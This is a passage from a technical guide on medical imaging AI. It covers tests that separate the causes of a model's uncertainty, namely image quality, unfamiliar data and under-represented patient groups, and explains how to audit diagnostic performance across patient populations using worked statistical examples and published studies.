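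A larger set also does not show what made it larger. In the skin photographs, separate calibration produced larger sets for both the lightest and the darkest skin types. Lu and colleagues suggest that this happened for the lightest skin because it had more malignant lesions, and for the darkest because it made up only about 4% of the data. More photographs of dark skin might shrink the sets for those patients, but more photographs of light skin would help less if its lesions are intrinsically harder to tell apart.

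## Tests that separate the causes

To find out why a model is uncertain, a hospital can change one possible cause and keep the others fixed. If a sharper image of the same patient gets a lower uncertainty score, for example, poor image quality was probably at least part of the problem. Five tests follow this approach:

| Test | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rescan the patient | Motion, noise and other faults | The patient, the model and usually the scanner |
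| Add simulated artefacts to clean images | Image quality | The patients, the scanner and the model |
| Compare images of different measured quality | Image quality | The patient group and scanner |
| Compare images at different distances from the training images | Familiarity | Image quality |
| Retrain with more or fewer patients from the group | The training data | The test images |

Rescanning, adding artefacts and retraining all change something deliberately. Comparing existing images gives weaker evidence, because patients with poor or unusual images may differ from other patients in ways that nobody measured.

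### Rescanning the same patient

The 70-year-old in the stroke example has the same anatomy in both scans, so if a clear repeat scan lowers the uncertainty, the blur probably caused the difference, unless the bleed changed between scans. If the 24-year-old lies still for two scans and the uncertainty stays high, motion is an unlikely cause. But the repeat scan can't show whether the cause is a shortage of young patients in the training data or something else.

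Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues used this design when they tested their ensemble on a public set of scans of volunteers who lay still or nodded. To check that the link between image quality and uncertainty was not due to chance, they shuffled the quality ratings 10,000 times within each person's scans. Their comparison of good and medium-quality scans included only the 37 people who had both, so it could have missed a small difference. All the volunteers were healthy and were scanned on the same scanner, so the experiment could not show whether motion affects some patient groups more than others.

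Uncertainty scores can fall after a repeat scan even when the new image is no better. Suppose scores average 0.30 across all patients, and the correlation between scores from two equally good scans of the same patient is 0.7. If a hospital rescans only high-scoring patients, whose scores average 0.60, their new scores will average about 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.51. This is called regression to the mean. To measure it, the hospital could also rescan some patients who had equally high scores but clear images.

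If the scanner causes the fault, the hospital may need to repeat the scan on a different one, but that also changes how closely the image resembles the model's training data. Each repeat X-ray or CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation.

### Adding the same artefact to every group

Developers can add the same artefact to clean images from each patient group and compare the model's uncertainty before and after. Suppose average uncertainty rises from 0.10 to 0.40 in one group and from 0.25 to 0.55 in another. The artefact adds 0.30 to both groups, and the difference of 0.15 between them was already present in the clean images. If uncertainty in the second group had risen to 0.75, the artefact would have affected that group more.

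Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *FairSAM*, proposed a measure of such differences, which they tested on datasets that included photographs of faces. For each group s, they calculate how much performance M changes when the images are damaged, then compare the two groups:

Δ_s = |M(clean, s) − M(damaged, s)|

disparity = |Δ_A − Δ_B|

If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% in group A and from 85% to 65% in group B, the disparity is 10 percentage points.

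Their definition takes the clean result from training images and the damaged result from test images. A network usually does better on images it was trained on, and this advantage can be larger for a group with few examples, so the disparity could include some of the effect of under-representation. A hospital can avoid this by comparing clean and damaged copies of the same test images.

The "clean" images may not be equally clean in every group. Shaw and colleagues acknowledged that they had treated the original scans for their early MRI model as free of artefacts, which may have inflated the model's estimates of task uncertainty. Suppose the original noise has a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 3 in group B, whose hospital has an older scanner. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 4 to both groups gives totals of √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.1 for group A and √(3² + 4²) = 5 for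 group B, so group B's images are still noisier.

Uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer cannot exceed one bit, so if a group's uncertainty starts at 0.8 bits, it can rise by only 0.2, however badly the artefact affects that group. Developers should therefore also measure the change in accuracy.

### Changing the patient's group in a generated image

Instead of damaging the image and leaving the patient unchanged, researchers can try to change the patient's group and leave everything else unchanged. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, did this with self-reported race in chest X-rays. Their test has four steps:

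1. A network compresses each X-ray into a list of numbers.
2. Another network adjusts the list to remove information about race.
3. An image generator uses the adjusted list to produce a version of the X-ray for each racial group.
4. The diagnostic model reads all the versions, and a statistical test checks whether its predictions depend on race.

A model passes if its average prediction ŷ satisfies

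E[ŷ | do(A = a), Z = z] = E[ŷ | do(A = a′), Z = z]

for any two racial groups a and a′. Here Z stands for everything else about the image, such as anatomy and imaging conditions. The term do(A = a) means that the researchers set race to a in the generated image, rather than selecting patients from that group.

Ma and colleagues ran the test on 100 disease classifiers for each of two X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. It detected bias in about 96% of the strongly biased models and raised false alarms for about 15% of the least biased ones. If a regulator tested 20 strongly biased models and 80 from the least biased category, the test would flag about 19 of the 20 and 12 of the 80, so more than a third of its alarms would count as false. Some of those 12 alarms might be justified, though, because the least biased category can include models that depend slightly on race.

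Nobody knows how a real patient's X-ray would look if only their race were different, so the researchers used the compressed images from their own generator to decide which models were biased. The test and the standard used to judge it could therefore share the same mistakes. On artificial data with known answers, the test detected 96.1% of biased models but wrongly flagged 22.0% of fair ones.

The test also may not separate race from acquisition settings. A classifier could distinguish real X-rays from two racial groups with an AUC of at least 0.96. After the generator converted one group's images, the AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.59, so the conversion had changed most of what the classifier used to recognise race. Lotter showed that classifiers recognise race partly from acquisition settings. If one group has more portable X-rays, changing the patient's race may also make the image look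 more like a portable one, and the effect of that change would look like dependence on race. Ma and colleagues suggest extending the method to hospitals and imaging sites, which could help check for this problem.

Passing the test would not rule out under-representation. A model could give the same wrong answer for every version of an image because it had trained on too few patients with that form of the disease.

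### Measuring image quality without the model

To find out how much of a group's uncertainty comes from poor images, a hospital needs a measure of image quality that does not depend on the model. If it defines poor images as those with high uncertainty, it cannot test whether poor quality explains the uncertainty. Radiologists can rate the images without knowing the patient's group or the model's output. Software such as MRIQC can also measure noise, ghosting and other faults in MRI scans.

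A weak measure of image quality can make a patient group look harder for the model than it is. Shaw and colleagues found that the signal-to-noise ratio was a significantly worse indicator of segmentation quality than their model's artefact variance. If a hospital adjusted for that ratio alone, much of the effect of poor images could remain in the gap between groups, and the hospital might blame the training data. It should first check that its quality measure predicts errors on the task within each group.

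### Measuring distance from the training images

A hospital can also measure how far an image lies from training images of the same patient group and, separately, from training images taken on the same scanner. It would find many training images from the scanner but few from the age band for the 24-year-old in the stroke example, and the reverse for the 60-year-old on the new scanner. If uncertainty rises with distance among clear images of one patient group from one scanner, unfamiliar anatomy or disease is a plausible cause.

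Xu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation Under Distribution Shift via Difference Reconstruction*, measured unfamiliarity by reconstructing images from a network's internal representation. Their method, DRUE, makes one reconstruction from the last block of layers before the network's prediction and another from the block before it. The score is the total difference between the two reconstructions:

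U(x) = ‖x̂₁ − x̂₀‖₁

Xu and colleagues trained a glaucoma classifier on one set of retinal photographs and tested how well each score distinguished those photographs from images in other datasets. The table gives the AUC:

| Unfamiliar images | DRUE | Monte Carlo dropout | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA, retinal photographs | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| ACRIMA, retinal photographs | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
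| HAM10000, skin photographs | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Entropy tended to be lower for the PAPILA photographs than for the familiar ones, so it would have misled a clinic that relied on it. DRUE did much better, although most of its advantage may not come from comparing two reconstructions, since a version with only one reached 0.86 on PAPILA.

A high DRUE score does not show why an image is unfamiliar. The retinal datasets differ in how the photographs were taken and may also include different kinds of patients. Artefacts can make an image unfamiliar too, so a hospital should compare distances only among images of similar quality.

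### Uncertainty about multiple sclerosis lesions

Molchanova, Gordaliza and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Uncertainty in Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Segmentation Beyond Prediction Errors*, measured image quality and distance from the training data together, along with many other features. They trained an ensemble of five networks on MRI scans from a hospital in Basel to outline lesions in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and tested it on other patients from Basel and on patients from Lausanne. The study included 206 patients.

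Their uncertainty score for each lesion measures how far the five outlines L₁ to L₅ differ from the ensemble's outline L:

uncertainty = 1 − (1/5) Σ IoU(L, L_k)

IoU is the area two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover. If the five values are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the uncertainty is 0.3.

Molchanova and colleagues described each lesion by 156 features. These included its size, shape, brightness and location, its distance from the training lesions, 13 measures of image quality, and patient details such as age and sex. They then fitted a linear model to predict uncertainty from the features. The table shows R², the share of the variation in uncertainty that the features explained, with a separate model for each set of patients:

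| | Basel, training patients | Basel, new patients | Lausanne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Dice score | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| R², all features | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| R², without patient-level features | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| R², accuracy of the outline only | 0.24 | 0.23 | −0.01 |

Lesion size and shape mattered most. Small or elongated lesions, which have a large surface for their volume, tended to have higher uncertainty, with a typical correlation of 0.61. The correlation between uncertainty and distance from the nearest training lesion was only 0.13 to 0.32. Image quality and patient details generally mattered little, and removing all patient-level features hardly changed R².

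Image quality may still matter despite these results. All the Basel scans came from one machine with a standard protocol, so quality may have varied too little to explain much. Most of the five doctors who answered a questionnaire said that artefacts and blur made lesions harder to mark.

Part of the link between lesion size and uncertainty is probably arithmetical. One network might miss a one-voxel layer on one side of a cube-shaped lesion. If the lesion is three voxels wide, the network misses 9 of 27 voxels, and the IoU is 0.67. If the lesion is ten voxels wide, it misses 100 of 1,000 voxels, and the IoU is 0.90. The same mistake at the edge therefore produces more uncertainty for the smaller lesion.

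Small lesions are also hard for doctors to mark, which suggests aleatoric uncertainty. But Molchanova and colleagues note that some types of lesion may have been under-represented, which would add epistemic uncertainty. They describe their analysis as correlational, and they would need to retrain the ensemble with more small lesions to separate these explanations.

The drop in R² at Lausanne can't be attributed to a single cause either, because the scanner, protocol, patients and annotators all changed together. The estimate also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The analysis covered only lesions that the ensemble had outlined, because those it missed had no uncertainty score. Doctors had marked 758 lesions in the Lausanne scans, but the ensemble outlined only 273 regions, some of them false alarms.

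### Retraining with more or fewer patients

Retraining is the most direct test of under-representation. Developers keep the test images fixed and vary the number of training patients from one group, as for a learning curve. They should record both error and uncertainty, because a model that has learned a wrong rule may become less certain as it improves. For example, the five networks that all gave a 24-year-old with a haemorrhage a probability of 0.05 might disagree more after training on a few more young patients.

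| Result of adding patients from the group | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Error and uncertainty both fall | The group was under-represented |
| Error falls but uncertainty rises | The group was under-represented and the model was overconfident |
| Neither changes much | Intrinsic difficulty, wrong labels or too few added patients |

The new patients should have the same mix of diseases, scanners and image quality as the group's existing patients. If 500 more young patients all come from a hospital with a new scanner, the model could improve by learning about young brains or about the scanner. Developers can test for this by adding 500 older patients from the same hospital instead.

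If developers have no new patients to add, they can remove some existing ones from the training data. If removing half of a group's patients barely changes the error in that group, adding a similar number may not help much either. But developers can't tell from this what would happen with ten times as many patients, and a group with only a handful has few to remove.

Retraining can require a lot of computation. Training an ensemble of five networks on four different amounts of data, with ten random selections of patients for each, requires 200 networks. Larrazabal and colleagues retrained networks in this way to study sex balance in chest X-rays, but they measured accuracy, not uncertainty.

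### A worked example of standardisation

Standardisation estimates how much of the gap between two groups comes from a difference in image quality. It recalculates one group's average as if the group had the other's mix of good and poor images. The following invented figures describe a model's average uncertainty in two patient groups:

| | Share of poor images | Uncertainty, good images | Uncertainty, poor images |
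|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Group B | 40% | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The overall averages are

Group A: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.24

Group B: 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.45

The raw gap is 0.21. If group B had group A's mix of images, its average would be

0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.375

The gap would then be 0.375 − 0.24 = 0.135. The other 0.075 comes from group B's larger share of poor images.

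The remaining 0.135 comes entirely from good images, where group B's uncertainty is 0.15 higher. The training data may have included too few patients from group B, or the group's images may be intrinsically harder to read. Either would raise uncertainty on good images, so standardisation can't distinguish them, but retraining with more patients from group B could. Differences in scanner or disease may also contribute, as may differences in quality that the labels "good" and "poor" are too crude to capture.

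The answer also depends on which group's mix the hospital uses. If group A had group B's mix, its average would rise from 0.24 to 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.36. Image quality would then account for 0.12 of the gap and other causes for 0.09. The two mixes give different results because a poor image raises uncertainty by 0.40 in group A but by 0.25 in group B.

Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem when they divided a drop in accuracy between causes in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*. They used Shapley values, which average a cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could change. With two causes, this is the average of the two answers. In the example, image quality would account for (0.075 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.0975 and everything else for 0.1125. However, a hospital that plans to bring group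 B's images up to group A's standard should use 0.075, the change it could expect.

Gordaliza and colleagues studied 53 patients with multiple sclerosis from four centres, whose lesions seven experts had outlined. They separated the effects of image acquisition and of the experts' outlining habits on the Dice score:

| What the researchers changed | Effect of acquisition | Effect of outlining habits |
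|---|---|---|
| The expert | 1.6% ± 7.1% | 7.4% ± 8.9% |
| The imaging centre | 6.5% ± 9.1% | 2.6% ± 5.8% |

In each case, the deliberately changed cause had the larger average effect. But the effects varied so much that the averages would be a poor guide to any one comparison. Gordaliza and colleagues did not estimate the effect of patient group. They recommend checking the method on artificial data where the true causes are known.

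### When the groups do not overlap

Standardisation fails if everyone in group B was scanned on one machine and nobody in group A was. To adjust for the machine, the hospital would need the average uncertainty for group A on group B's machine, or for group B on group A's. It has no images of either kind, and scanning more patients from each group on the same machines as before would not supply them.

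Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, build this requirement into their method. If p(x) is how common a case x is in the training data and q(x) is how common it is in the new data, they compare the two datasets on cases weighted by

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The weight is zero for any case that appears in only one dataset. If the description of a case includes the scanner, and the two groups never share a scanner, every weight is zero and no comparison is possible. Leaving the scanner out would allow a comparison, but the result would combine the effects of scanner and group.

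Where the data do overlap, Cai and colleagues divide the increase in a model's error into three parts:

| Source of the extra error | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| More cases that are hard but familiar | Give such cases more weight in training |
| A changed relationship between the input and the answer | Collect new labels or add other inputs |
| Cases that were rare or absent in training | Collect such cases and retrain |

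A hospital could not use the division between familiar and rare cases to decide whether to repeat a scan, because blurry scans and scans of young patients could both be rare in the training data. Cai and colleagues also warn that the boundary can be somewhat arbitrary.

They applied the method to satellite images using a network's internal features instead of the pixels. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) recommends a similar approach for its own method, which also assumes overlap, and notes that analysing images directly needs more work.

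Public datasets often lack the overlap between patient groups and scanners needed to separate the two causes. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) describes training a model on one collection of retinal photographs and testing it on two others. The scanners, the patients and how common the disease is all change together, so a drop in performance on the new collections would not show which change was responsible.

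A hospital can create overlap by scanning some patients from each group on both machines.

### Identifying what changed at a new hospital

When a model moves to a new hospital, its scores may change simply because the disease is more or less common there. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, developed a way to distinguish this from a change in the images themselves. It needs a reference set of images like those used to validate the model, but no labels for the new images:

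1. Compare the model's outputs and the image features in the two sets. If neither differs significantly, the method reports no shift.
2. Use the model's outputs to estimate how common each diagnosis is in the new images.
3. Resample the reference images to match those proportions. If the image features no longer differ, the change in how common the disease is explains the shift.
4. If the features still differ, the images have changed. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, how common the disease is has changed as well.

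Suppose 10% of the reference patients have pneumonia, compared with an estimated 20% at the new hospital. If the difference disappears when the reference set is adjusted to 20%, the hospital may only need to recalibrate the model's probabilities. Recalibration could make the model worse if the cause were a new scanner.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They created shifts by changing the mix of diagnoses, scanners, sexes or source datasets. With 500 new images, the method correctly identified changes in how common a diagnosis was 85% of the time and changes in acquisition 89% of the time. For mammograms, the acquisition tests used 250 exams of four images each. When both the disease rate and the images had changed, the method was right 85% of the time with 1,000 images.

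The diagnostic model's outputs alone revealed fewer than 5% of changes in the share of women among chest X-ray patients. Features from networks trained without labels revealed 85% of these changes with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. Features from the diagnostic model did less well, probably because it had learned to ignore details irrelevant to diagnosis. Developers who measure an image's distance from the training data should therefore be cautious about using the diagnostic model's own features.

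The method can't distinguish a change in patients from a change in scanners, because both change the images. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding records of patient and scanner characteristics. The method also needs a few hundred images, so it can help a hospital investigate a model but not decide what to do about one patient's scan.

### An order for the tests

No published study appears to have run all five tests on one clinical model. Gordaliza and colleagues come closest to a combined analysis, but they compared acquisition with outlining habits and did not include patient groups. The following order starts with the cheaper tests and leaves retraining until last:

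1. If the model has moved to a new hospital, check whether only the frequency of the disease has changed. If so, recalibration may be enough.
2. Measure image quality without the model, and count the images for each combination of patient group, scanner and quality. If two groups share no scanner, scan some patients from both groups on the same machine before trying to separate the causes.
3. Standardise the gap for image quality. If little of it remains, work on the scanner, the protocol or patient movement before collecting more training data.
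4. Add the same artefacts to clean images from each group. This checks whether poor quality really raises uncertainty and whether it affects one group more.
5. Among clear images, test whether uncertainty rises with distance from the training images, looking separately at patient group and scanner.
6. Rescan a small sample of patients, including some whose first images were clear, to check whether the effect of simulated artefacts also holds for real ones.
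7. Check the labels, then retrain with more or fewer patients from the group. Of these tests, only retraining can show whether the uncertainty left on clear images comes from scarcity or is likely to remain however many similar patients the developers add.

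## Auditing performance across patient populations

An audit measures how well a model works for different groups of patients, so that developers and hospitals know which gaps to explain. An audit by age alone might show that the stroke model does worse on young patients, but not whether those patients were more often scanned on an unfamiliar scanner. Auditors should therefore report results for each combination of patient group, scanner and image quality, as well as the overall result for each group.

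### What to report

A hospital turns the model's probability into an answer by setting a threshold above which the model reports the disease. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags at that threshold. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom it flags.

| Measure | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and false positive rate at the hospital's own threshold | How often the model misses disease or raises a false alarm |
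| AUC | How well the model ranks diseased patients above healthy ones, whatever the threshold |
| Calibration | Whether the stated probabilities match how common the disease is |
| Confident errors, such as diseased patients given a probability below 0.1 | Mistakes that referral by uncertainty would not catch |
| Referral rate, and accuracy on the cases the model keeps | How much of the model's benefit the group receives |
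| Rates of rescanning and of discarded scans | How often the group's images are too poor to use |

Two groups can have the same AUC but different error rates. Suppose scores in group A are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for healthy patients and 2 for diseased ones. In group B, every score is 0.5 higher. With a shared threshold of 1, the results are

| | AUC | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
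|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.92 | 84% | 16% |
| Group B | 0.92 | 93% | 31% |

Raising group B's threshold to 1.5 would make the groups equal without any retraining.

Chest X-ray models seem to show racial gaps in false positive rate even when their AUC doesn't differ significantly between groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers, one for each combination of nine pretrained networks and 13 findings. At the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC-CXR, false positive rates differed significantly between racial groups for 107 of the classifiers. The median gap was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the hospital that supplied CheXpert, the gap was significant for 54 classifiers, with a median of 6. No racial gap in AUC was significant at either hospital.

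An audit that reports only false alarms or only detection rates can be misleading, because a group may fare better on one and worse on the other. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the classifiers typically raised false alarms on 13% of X-rays from Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% of those from White patients. But they detected only 50% of findings in Hispanic or Latino patients, compared with 70% in White patients.

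Balancing the pretraining data by race did not reduce the median gap in false positive rate, which was 0.096 with balanced data and 0.089 without, although the balanced set was less than a sixth of the size. The researchers suggest examining the threshold before retraining a model, but they did not test whether separate thresholds would remove the gaps. Separate thresholds would probably not be enough for age, because the AUC gap between age groups within hospitals was significant for 64 of the 117 classifiers.

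### Matching the remedy to the finding

Here is an invented audit of the stroke model that uses one threshold for all patients. A confident miss is a haemorrhage to which the model gave a probability below 0.1, and the column shows confident misses as a share of all haemorrhages.

| Patients and images | AUC | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Confident misses | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
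| Over 50, old scanner, clear | 0.95 | 85% | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| Over 50, new scanner, clear | 0.95 | 95% | 25% | 1% | 20% |
| Under 30, old scanner, clear | 0.86 | 60% | 10% | 25% | 8% |
| Over 50, old scanner, blurred | 0.83 | 70% | 20% | 8% | 25% |

The model ranks images from the new scanner as accurately as those from the old one, but its scores are too high. A new threshold for that scanner may be enough. If the AUC had fallen too, the developers would probably need training images from the new scanner.

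The results for patients under 30 are more worrying. The model confidently misses a quarter of their haemorrhages, yet it refers fewer of these patients than older ones. Referring a larger number of uncertain cases would not catch these errors. The hospital should send all scans from under-30s to a radiologist, or stop using the model for this group, until the developers have collected more scans from young patients and retrained it.

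| Finding | Remedy to consider first |
|---|---|
| Similar AUC but different error rates or poor calibration | Recalibrate, or change the threshold for that scanner or group |
| Lower AUC on clear images, and retraining with more patients helps | Collect more training data from the group |
| More poor images at one site | Change the scanning protocol, staff training or equipment there |
| Many confident errors | Restrict the intended use until a new model passes the audit |
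| Low AUC that more training data does not improve | Check the labels, then consider another type of test |
| Too few patients to tell | Collect more test cases, and tell users that the evidence is missing |

Recalibration is simplest when the disease is more common at a new hospital but otherwise looks the same. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the correction is

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the new hospital / odds of disease in the original data)

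Suppose 10% of the original patients had a haemorrhage, compared with 20% at the new hospital. The odds of disease rise from 0.11 to 0.25, a factor of 2.25. A predicted probability of 0.30 has odds of 0.43. Multiplying these odds by 2.25 gives 0.96, so the corrected probability is 0.49.

Restricting the intended use prevents errors, but it also denies the excluded patients any benefit from the model. An audit should therefore state which patients the restriction affects and what evidence would allow the developers to lift it.

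### Who bears the delay

Referral can widen performance gaps, and it takes time even when it works well. Suppose a hospital refers 10% of group A and 30% of group B, and each referral adds 40 minutes. The average extra wait is 4 minutes in group A and 12 in group B. The averages differ by only 8 minutes, but patients in group B are three times as likely to wait an extra 40 minutes, which could affect treatment for a suspected stroke.

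Referral may still be worthwhile for group B. If r is the share of diseased patients whom the model refers, the sensitivity of the whole process is

sensitivity = (1 − r) × model's sensitivity on kept cases + r × reader's sensitivity

If a model refers 30% of cases with disease to a reader, and the model detects 80% of those it keeps while the reader detects 95% of those referred, together they detect 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 95% = 84.5%. An audit should report this figure for each group, along with the time from the first scan to the final answer. The model's accuracy on the cases it keeps doesn't show whether the readers had enough time, or enough experience with the group, to handle the rest.

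Rescanning takes the patient's time and a slot on the scanner. If most of group B attends one hospital with an old scanner, frequent rescans will lengthen the queue there. Patients in group B could then wait longer even when their first scan is clear.

### How many patients an audit needs

An audit estimates sensitivity from a limited number of diseased patients. If the true sensitivity is p and the audit includes n diseased patients, the 95% confidence interval extends on each side by about

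1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a true sensitivity of 85%, this gives

| Diseased patients in the group | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | 85% ± 10 points |
| 200 | 85% ± 5 points |
| 1,000 | 85% ± 2 points |

With 50 diseased patients, an audit could easily report a sensitivity of 76% or 94% for a model that truly detects 85%.

Healthy patients don't count towards n. If 2% of a hospital's scans come from patients under 30, and 2% of those show a haemorrhage, the hospital would need about 125,000 scans to find 50 young patients with a haemorrhage. It would do better to search for such cases deliberately, perhaps with other hospitals.

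The formula is unreliable for very small groups. If an audit included four young patients with a haemorrhage and the model detected all four, the formula would give an interval of zero width at 100%. An exact calculation would give a range from 40% to 100%.

Comparing two groups requires more patients than measuring one. An audit needs about 250 diseased patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between sensitivities of 85% and 75%, and about 900 in each group if the sensitivities are 85% and 80%.

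Dividing patient groups further by scanner and image quality makes the shortage worse. Four age bands, two sexes, three scanners and two levels of image quality make 48 combinations. If 1,000 diseased patients were spread evenly among them, each would have about 21, and the interval would extend about 15 percentage points either side of the estimate. Auditors can still publish the full table, but they should choose a few important comparisons in advance and make sure they have enough patients for those.

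Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises audits that compare a measured gap with a fixed limit regardless of the group's size. Such audits raise false alarms in small groups and can miss real gaps in large ones. Ferrara instead uses a standard significance test for large groups and Bayesian inference for small ones, and calculates the smallest gap an audit could detect in a group of a given size. Publishing that figure would show which groups were too small for the audit to be informative.

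An audit that finds no performance gap between patient groups can be hard to interpret. *KAISEN* (2026), which examines when the components of fairness audits stop working, points out that an audit may find no gap because there is none, because it tested the wrong features, or because the group was too small. The result looks the same in all three cases.

#### The audit's uncertainty and the model's uncertainty

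A confidence interval in an audit describes uncertainty about the model's average performance, not about any patient's diagnosis. Adding test patients narrows the interval without changing the model. Training on more patients may reduce the model's epistemic uncertainty, but it doesn't narrow the interval by itself.

An audit's uncertainty about a model's performance can be high when the model's own uncertainty is low, and vice versa. An audit of 1,000 diseased patients might show that a model's sensitivity is 60%, give or take 3 points, so the auditors would know precisely how badly it performs. In another case, five networks might agree closely on every young patient, but an audit with only four haemorrhages in that group could not show whether they were usually right.

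A shortage of patients from under-represented groups often affects both training and testing. If a developer finds 100 more young patients with a haemorrhage, using them all for training might improve the model but would leave none of them for testing whether it had improved. Using them all for testing would measure the model's performance on this group but would not improve it.

### Gaps that arise by chance

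Auditors often report the absolute gap between two groups, regardless of which group did better. Sampling error makes this figure too large on average when the true gap is small. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, give the example of a model whose true detection rate for positive cases is 50% in both groups. With 500 positive cases from one group and 2,000 from the other, the average measured gap is about 2 percentage points.

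The reason is that positive and negative errors no longer cancel out. The measured difference has a standard error of

√(0.25/500 + 0.25/2,000) = 0.025

or 2.5 points. The average size of a normally distributed error, ignoring its sign, is about 0.8 times the standard error, which gives 2 points.

Reporting the gap between the best and worst of many groups inflates the result further. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 85% in every group, and each group has 200 diseased patients. The gap between the highest and lowest measured sensitivity would still average about 3 percentage points by chance with two groups, 5 with four and 8 with ten.

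*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* estimated how large a performance gap chance would produce by drawing 1,000 new samples of patients at random from its test set. Across all the chest X-ray patients, the median racial gap in AUC was 0.059. If the models had worked equally well for every racial group, chance alone would typically have produced a gap of 0.035.

A measured gap between patient groups can exceed the average gap expected by chance and still be due to chance. At the MIMIC-CXR hospital, the median racial gap in AUC was 0.060, while chance alone would produce an average gap of 0.046. A gap would typically have to reach about 0.082 to be distinguishable from chance, even before correcting for the number of models tested.

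The study therefore does not show that the models ranked images equally well for all racial groups. To check how sensitive their test was, the researchers shuffled patients' recorded race and then added random noise to the scores of the smallest group. The test detected a difference only 25% of the time when the typical measured gap in AUC was 0.042, and 64% of the time when it was 0.078.

The shuffled data also showed why audits should not treat images from the same patient as independent. Many patients had several X-rays, and a model that makes a mistake on one may well repeat it on the others. The test wrongly found a difference in false positive rates 52% of the time when it treated every X-ray as independent, but about 5% of the time, as intended, when it took account of which X-rays came from the same patient.

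Combining hospitals can also make a difference between hospitals look like a racial gap. The racial gap in AUC was significant for 40 of the 117 classifiers across all patients, but for none within either hospital. All the Hispanic or Latino patients in the test came from one hospital and most of the Asian patients from the other, so part of the combined gap could have been a difference between hospitals. But the median gap within the MIMIC-CXR hospital was no smaller than the combined one, so it may have lost significance there mainly because there were fewer patients.

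Auditors face the same problem when they check whether a remedy has worked. Ceross and Zhu add an update to their example that increases the true gap from 0 to 5 points. The measured increase averages only about 3 points, because sampling error inflates the gap before the update by about 2 points and the gap after it by almost nothing. Averaging ten such audits makes the estimate more stable but leaves it at about 3 points.

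A method that gives more definite answers isn't necessarily more reliable. In one simulation, Ceross and Zhu ran 2,000 audits and calculated confidence intervals from the same data in two ways. The second method's intervals were the same width but placed differently. It increased the number of correct conclusions from 78 to 376, but also the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. Thirteen of the 43 wrong conclusions were that an update had reduced the gap.

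Auditors should also report each group's results, not just the gap between groups, because an update can narrow the gap by making the model worse for the group it served better.

### When group labels are missing

Many datasets don't record the information an audit needs. A figure published by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) summarises the medical imaging datasets on Kaggle, a data-sharing website. Most reported no demographic information. The rest gave only age, sex or both, apart from one that also gave race.

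Patients with missing labels may differ from other patients, for example because staff had no time to ask questions in an emergency. An audit should report results for these patients as a separate group instead of leaving them out. It should also define its labels. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the example of a hospital that records sex at birth while the manufacturer uses self-reported sex.

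Scanner type and image quality are often easier to obtain than demographic information. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* combined 53 public datasets and compiled the scanner maker, site, country, operators and image quality. It could include patient demographics only where the original datasets had them. The scanner and quality records made it possible to compare kidney images by maker and heart images by quality.

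Even with such records, some causes of poor performance cannot be separated. One of the team's test sets came from Sierra Leone and Tanzania, where operators with one hour of training used handheld probes connected to smartphones. If the model had done badly there, the cause could have been the patients, the probes or the operators.

#### Finding groups from the images

Another approach is to let an algorithm search for groups of patients on whom the model performs differently. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compared such groups with groups based on recorded information, for a model that detects an enlarged heart:

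| Range across groups | Groups from recorded information | Groups found by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80–94% | 61–92% |
| Sensitivity | 39–60% | 10–98% |
| AUC | 0.82–0.88 | 0.67–0.89 |

An audit that used only the recorded groups would have missed a group in which the model detected just 10% of enlarged hearts. But the range in sensitivity across the discovered groups, from 10% to 98%, probably exaggerates how much the model's ability varied. The share of patients with an enlarged heart ranged from 8% to 61% across these groups, and a model tends to give higher scores to kinds of image that often show the disease. A single threshold would then produce high sensitivity in some groups and low sensitivity in others. Only one discovered group had an AUC significantly different from that of the remaining patients.

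Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, used groups found from image appearance to train fairer models. Their method has three steps:

1. A network turns each image into a list of numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm groups images with similar lists, using a statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters.
3. The developers retrain the model to reduce its errors on the worst cluster, or to narrow the gap between clusters.

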